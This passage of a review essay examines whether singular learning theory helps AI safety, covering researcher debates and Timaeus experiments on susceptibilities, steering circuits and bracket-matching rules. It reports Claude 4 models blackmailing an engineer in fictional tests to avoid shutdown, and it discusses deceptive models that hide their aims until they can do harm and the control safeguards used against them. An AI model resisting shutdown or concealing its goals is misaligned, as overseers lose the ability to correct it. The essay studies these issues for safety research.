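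Opinions on this gap don't divide neatly between SLT's critics and its supporters. Skalse, who thinks SLT explains little about generalisation, calls it a minor issue, because in experiments SGD finds much the same functions as Bayesian sampling. Murfet thinks it matters more. Vaintrob, in the earlier comment, thought it much more important than many people realise, and held that without it nobody could explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition when they could generalise. Skalse replied that a memorising solution also has some posterior probability, so it should appear now and then, and asked whether it appears more often than the theory predicts. That would be a useful test of the general worry about SGD, because researchers could compare the observed frequency with the predicted one.

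How much the gap between SGD and the posterior matters also depends on the use. Researchers read structure from the landscape by sampling around the trained weights, so it makes little difference how training reached them. The gap matters more for patterning, which relies on SGD following the posterior.

### Usefulness for safety

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the practical objection to Murfet in the comments on Järviniemi's dialogue. Murfet had argued for SLT from the problem of generalisation, much as Hoogland later did. Greenblatt took this to mean that understanding training better is generally good, which he found a reasonable case but a weaker one than the case for more direct plans. The published experiments did not strengthen it much, because researchers could have answered the same questions without SLT. They can check whether a network has memorised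 its training data by trying it on new inputs, for instance, but such a test would not expose a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm.

Murfet replied that the experiments were meant to validate the instrument on questions with known answers before anyone relied on it elsewhere. In mid-2023 he had also used the free energy formula to predict stages in which the loss barely moves while the LLC falls, and the study of two small transformers later found three. Greenblatt thought changes that large would show up on almost any measure. Murfet answered that one could measure thousands of things, and without the LLC nobody would have known which to watch. This seems a fair defence of the LLC as a detector, though it doesn't provide the requested case where ordinary tests fail. Murfet granted that "the pudding has yet to arrive", and Greenblatt said that verified predictions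 about a model's behaviour after fine-tuning would change his view substantially.

Greenblatt prefers to assume the worst about a model and test whether it could cause a disaster despite the safeguards around it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and others as an example of effort going into such guardrails, an approach that would make sense if understanding networks deeply enough is intractable. They reply that interpretability researchers have already found rich structure in large language models, and that larger models may even be easier to interpret. They concede that the depth of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. But they take encouragement from astronomers, who came to understand the interiors of stars, which once looked like the least accessible places in the universe.

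Two leading interpretability teams have since narrowed their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. Neither team was working on SLT, but both had shared the hope of understanding a whole network. Lindsey's reasons partly support Hoogland's case, however, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written output less informative and increases the need to look inside them.

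The theory could also make AI more capable. Murfet has said that explaining scaling laws, the regular way models improve with size and data, might let developers make faster progress or get the same abilities from smaller systems. If engineering alone would stall before it produced AI as capable as people, theoretical research would probably do more harm than good. Murfet thinks the risk is worth taking because engineering won't stall, and developers already know enough to build such systems but not to align them. The rapid progress since then supports his view that engineering won't stall, but it doesn't show that SLT would help alignment more than capability.

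### Whether trial and error is enough

One objection is that developers built today's models with little theory and may be able to align them the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that tinkerers also built the early steam engines without thermodynamics, but that safe operation came to require a theory of heat as builders raised temperatures and pressures and fatal accidents led to British and French government investigations. They also argue that nuclear reactors could never have run safely on rules of thumb. These analogies suggest that theory becomes necessary under extreme conditions, but not that it must come first or that SLT is the right theory. Murfet uses the same history to raise the opposite worry, since thermodynamics also helped engineers build much more powerful engines.

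*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence than analogies. It describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which would sometimes blackmail an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%.

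A quite different dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

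This is a substantial success for trial and error, and SLT played no part in it. The team identified a cause, tried many datasets, and found some whose effects carried over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) suggests that the search will get easier. Claude, working autonomously, found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it tackled, as measured by public benchmarks, without making the models less capable. If AI systems can repeat this process thousands of times, a theory for choosing the data becomes less appealing.

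But the loop needs a test that reveals the failure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in the test can hide a problem without removing it. They don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and they say this limits how well they can predict what will happen in new settings. Anthropic cautions that its automated evaluations are only proxies, and that it did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training. By December Lindsey was writing that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These texts support Hoogland's claim that developers can't reliably foresee what models will learn from their data. They offer no evidence that SLT would solve the problem, since nobody in them used it to predict which dataset would work.

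### Where the sides part

The most important disagreement for research is over whether measurements around a trained network's weights can reveal how it will behave in untested cases. Skalse would look for the answer in the mapping from weights to functions, and Vaintrob in the physics of systems with very many parts, while Hoogland and Murfet expect to find it in the geometry of the loss landscape. Greenblatt could accept any of these views and still put the effort elsewhere, caring more about whether an answer would arrive in time and improve on safeguards designed for the worst case. The dispute over trial and error depends on how many dangerous failures tests will reveal while developers can still correct them. If tests reveal nearly all of them, better datasets and faster iteration may be enough. That approach has the most difficulty with a model that conceals its aims, which is also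 the case where SLT's usefulness is least established.

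## Experiments on reading and steering what a network learns

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Timaeus published experiments on both halves of Hoogland's programme, which are reading a network's internal structure and setting it through the training data. Most use susceptibilities, which measure how a network would respond to a small shift in its data.

### Measuring the response to data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the method. Suppose that a small fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code, and the rest from the usual mixture. The loss at weights w is then L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the usual data. As in LLC estimation, the posterior near the trained weights is proportional to exp(−t·L(w)), apart from the pull towards those weights. The shift in the data multiplies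 this by exp(−t·h·ΔL(w)), which takes probability away from weights that do badly on the new source. If φ(w) is some measurable property of the network and ⟨φ⟩ is its posterior average, the susceptibility at h = 0 is

χ = (1/t) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The covariance is positive when φ and ΔL tend to rise together as the weights vary. A sampler estimates it by moving through weights near the trained ones and recording both quantities at each step.

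The two expressions agree for a single weight with L = w². If the loss on the new source is 2w², then ΔL = w², and φ can also be w². The average of w² is 1/(2t) before the shift and 1/(2t(1 + h)) after it, so its derivative at h = 0 is −1/(2t). Dividing by t gives χ = −1/(2t²), which is also minus the variance of w².

In the language model experiments, φ is the rise in the overall loss when only one attention head's weights change. The new source can be as small as a single token in a single context, so every token gets one susceptibility per head. After the head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable, so the head presumably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less probable. Baker and colleagues call these two cases expression and suppression.

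### Known circuits and new structure

Baker and colleagues tried this on the 3-million-parameter language model from the study of training stages, which has two layers of eight attention heads each. They looked for the main directions in which the susceptibilities varied. The largest accounted for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The next largest separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs. A third direction corresponded less clearly to heads that match brackets. Earlier work had already identified these heads, so the experiment tested the method against known results.

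In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted each token by its 16 susceptibilities at several points in training, using a technique that reduces high-dimensional data to a few dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The cloud of points was long and thin at first, then thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as the induction circuit formed. Meanwhile, some of the space characters broke away from the rest and formed a "spacing fin", in which a token's position depended on how many spaces came before it. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, which nobody had noticed before. Wang and colleagues found this regularity in the model's responses but can't explain what algorithm produces it. They suspect the fin is so prominent partly because their tokenizer produces many single spaces.

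In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues searched for such regularities without relying on plots. They computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. A clustering algorithm found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Asterisks fall into different clusters depending on whether they mean multiplication or mark italics, while several letters share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Another language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly chosen clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

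For comparison, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if, for at least 80% of the tokens sampled from that cluster, the feature's activation was roughly in the top tenth of its values across the surrounding text. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match.

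Almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so few of the matches are likely to be accidents. But the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because no autoencoders were available for the smaller one, and there were about 98,000 to choose from. The 50.8% is the share of clusters that have a counterpart among the features, not the share of features that the clusters recover, which could be very small. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the figure, because several features usually describe one token while their algorithm puts each token in at most one cluster.

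They also tested whether the loss landscape contributes to the results. When they replaced the posterior samples with random noise of equal size in every direction, the algorithm found only 288 clusters and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The landscape therefore matters, but the control doesn't distinguish degeneracy from ordinary curvature. It is also compatible with Vaintrob's view that such results support statistical physics more than SLT itself.

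### Reading larger models

The 510 clusters remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they reran the clustering on those models, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The larger models presumably have at least as much structure, and they suggest the count fell because sampling is harder in more dimensions and responses to many patterns may blur together.

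A group outside Timaeus has since checked this kind of measurement against a circuit it had identified independently. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets. They first found the responsible components by intervening on the network, for example by deleting a component's output. They then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 saved checkpoints. If the geometry of that landscape reflects how the network works, a component's geometry should change when its causal effect on the predictions changes.

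Changes in curvature partly tracked changes in causal effect, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which is little help in locating a circuit. The number of directions in which a component's weights are constrained is closer to the LLC and was more specific to each component. This count tracked causal changes across components in general, but not the further growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

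Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual sampler. At standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions. With settings tight enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior. They cite LLC and susceptibility measurements in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and in a 9-billion-parameter reward model. If the sampler behaves the same way in those models, the measurements may describe a much wider region than the solution the network learned.

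### Inverting the measurement

To steer a network, Wang and Murfet solve their equation dμ = χ·dh for dh, the change in the data. The table χ usually covers far more kinds of data than structural measurements, which means that many different changes in the data would give the desired dμ. They take the smallest,

dh = χ⁺ · dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which does the work of an inverse when a table isn't square.

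Suppose one structure responds by 3 per unit of data A and 1 per unit of data B. Adding a third of a unit of A alone would produce a response of 1. The pseudoinverse gives 0.3 units of A and 0.1 of B, which produces the same response (3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1) with a slightly smaller change to the data, as measured by the sum of squares (0.10 instead of 0.11).

When there are many structures, the table can be split into pairs, each joining a pattern v in the data to a pattern u in the structure with a strength σ. Moving the data one unit along v moves the structure σ units along u, so moving the structure one unit along u requires moving the data 1/σ units along v. The direction that picked out the induction circuit is one such pair, so it was a natural first target.

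### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet scored the training tokens along that data pattern. Tokens with strongly negative scores mostly completed a repetition, such as the second appearance of a rare biological term. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting, all with the same 3-million-parameter architecture. Tokens with positive scores always kept a loss weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually for scores between the two groups.

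Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and copied more strongly. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. All the effects went in the predicted direction.

The data pattern contrasts repetitions with word endings, so it doesn't isolate repetition. Suppressing it also changed the model's responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. The unmodified model had the lowest loss on ordinary text and the model with a weight of 0 had the highest, as expected after removing a common and useful pattern.

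It is also not very surprising that a model that gets no credit for predicting repetitions doesn't learn to predict them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Chan and colleagues showed something similar in 2022 without using SLT. They found that transformers trained on synthetic sequences learned from context only if the data had certain properties, including items that recur in bursts. A simple rule that looked for repeated pairs of tokens might have worked as well as the susceptibilities, but Wang and Murfet didn't try one.

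### Choosing between two algorithms

The bracket experiment is a better test, because the right data are harder to guess. The task, which Wang and Murfet took from earlier work, is to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is properly nested. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. The omitted strings distinguish the two rules, because a network that checks nesting scores close to 1 on them and one that only counts scores close to 0.

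Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so by internal model selection the posterior should favour whichever has the lower LLC. For each training string, Wang and Murfet measured how much extra weight on that string would raise the LLC of the nesting solution (χᴺ) and of the counting solution (χᶜ). If the two sets of responses are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse formula reduces to weighting each string in proportion to χᶜ − χᴺ to promote nesting, or χᴺ − χᶜ to promote counting.

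Wang and Murfet scored 1,024 strings, using the three trained networks that did best on the omitted strings and the three that did worst, and looked at the most extreme cases instead of applying these weights directly. The strings that should favour counting were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. At the other extreme, the highest-ranked strings were valid ones with no obvious theme, so they turned to invalid strings that ranked nearly as high. These were "almost equal", with counts that differed by two. They wrote programs to generate more strings of each type, replaced some of the original invalid strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

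| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Rises for counting | Falls for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

As the theory predicted, all 100 networks in the "almost nested" experiment learned to count. This supports the method, because one could easily have expected the opposite. Someone who wanted a network to learn nesting might well have shown it near misses, but none of the networks shown near misses here learned nesting.

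Wang and Murfet chose the "almost equal" strings to make the counting solution more complex. Instead, the strings made both solutions simpler, and the nesting solution much more so. The networks still shifted towards nesting, as intended, because only the difference between the two LLCs matters when the losses are equal. But one of the calculation's two intermediate steps was wrong, so its success in this case may be partly due to luck.

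Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. They removed about 37,000 of the 100,000 original invalid strings to make room for the "almost nested" ones and about 67,000 for the "almost equal" ones. Another possible cause is that they chose invalid strings over the top-ranked valid ones, so the generated data matched the patterns indicated by the measurements less closely.

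Both rules agree on every string in the new datasets, so the experiment shows that the choice of data can determine which of two solutions a network learns, even when no example distinguishes them. To choose the data, however, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule, and they used the omitted strings to tell these networks apart. A developer worried about a deceptive model would similarly need both a deceptive model and an honest one, and some way of knowing which was which.

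### Costs and missing comparisons

Scoring the tokens for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the network on one example), while training the model took about 15 million. The scoring therefore took about 500 times as much computation as the training run, even though Wang and Murfet scored only enough text for about 4,000 steps and reused it for up to 20,000. Analysing a fixed sample of tokens at a single checkpoint takes only about three times as much computation as training.

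They expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models grow. The compute needed to train a model optimally grows roughly with the square of its size, whereas the compute needed to measure a fixed number of tokens and components grows only in proportion to its size. By this estimate, a job that takes 500 times as much compute as the training run at 3 million parameters would take half as much as the training run at 3 billion. But the induction experiment needed a score for every token in the training set, and larger models train on more tokens. That lower figure depends on replacing most of the measurements, for example with a second model that learns to predict them, which Wang and Murfet propose but have not tested.

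No experiment in *Patterning* compares susceptibilities with a simpler way of choosing data. Wang and Murfet discuss influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions, and methods that select data to improve benchmark scores, but they test neither. In two side experiments, they chose the data by hand after looking at the plots. Collapsing runs of spaces into single spaces broke up the spacing fin, and replacing some closing curly brackets with long runs of them produced a new fin for brackets. These results support the general idea that training data shape a network's structure, and they show that a person can sometimes find the right data without solving the equation.

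Wang and Murfet presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. They acknowledge that the link between their measurements and safety properties needs further study, and neither experiment tested a safety property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about what models learn from that data, but that researchers rarely make such changes at realistic scale because of the cost.

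### Reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's predictions for reinforcement learning on the mouse and cheese task. They trained 25 networks with the cheese in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The networks typically went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed for the corner, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The mean LLC estimates for these stages were 28, 126 and 329, so complexity rose with each jump to a better policy, as the theory predicts.

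The LLC also drifted down during the final stage while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy, which a behavioural test would not detect. The researchers identified the three stages from the mouse's behaviour, so the experiment validates the LLC as a measure of complexity but does not show a case where developers would need it.

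The corner-seeking stage also depended on the training conditions. When the cheese appeared in a random place in at least 60% of episodes and taking a slower route reduced the mouse's reward very little, the networks went directly from wandering to seeking the cheese. Elliott and colleagues found this by trying a grid of settings. They propose using susceptibilities to choose changes to the training conditions in advance, by calculating how a network would respond to a different reward or different starting positions, but they have not yet tried it.
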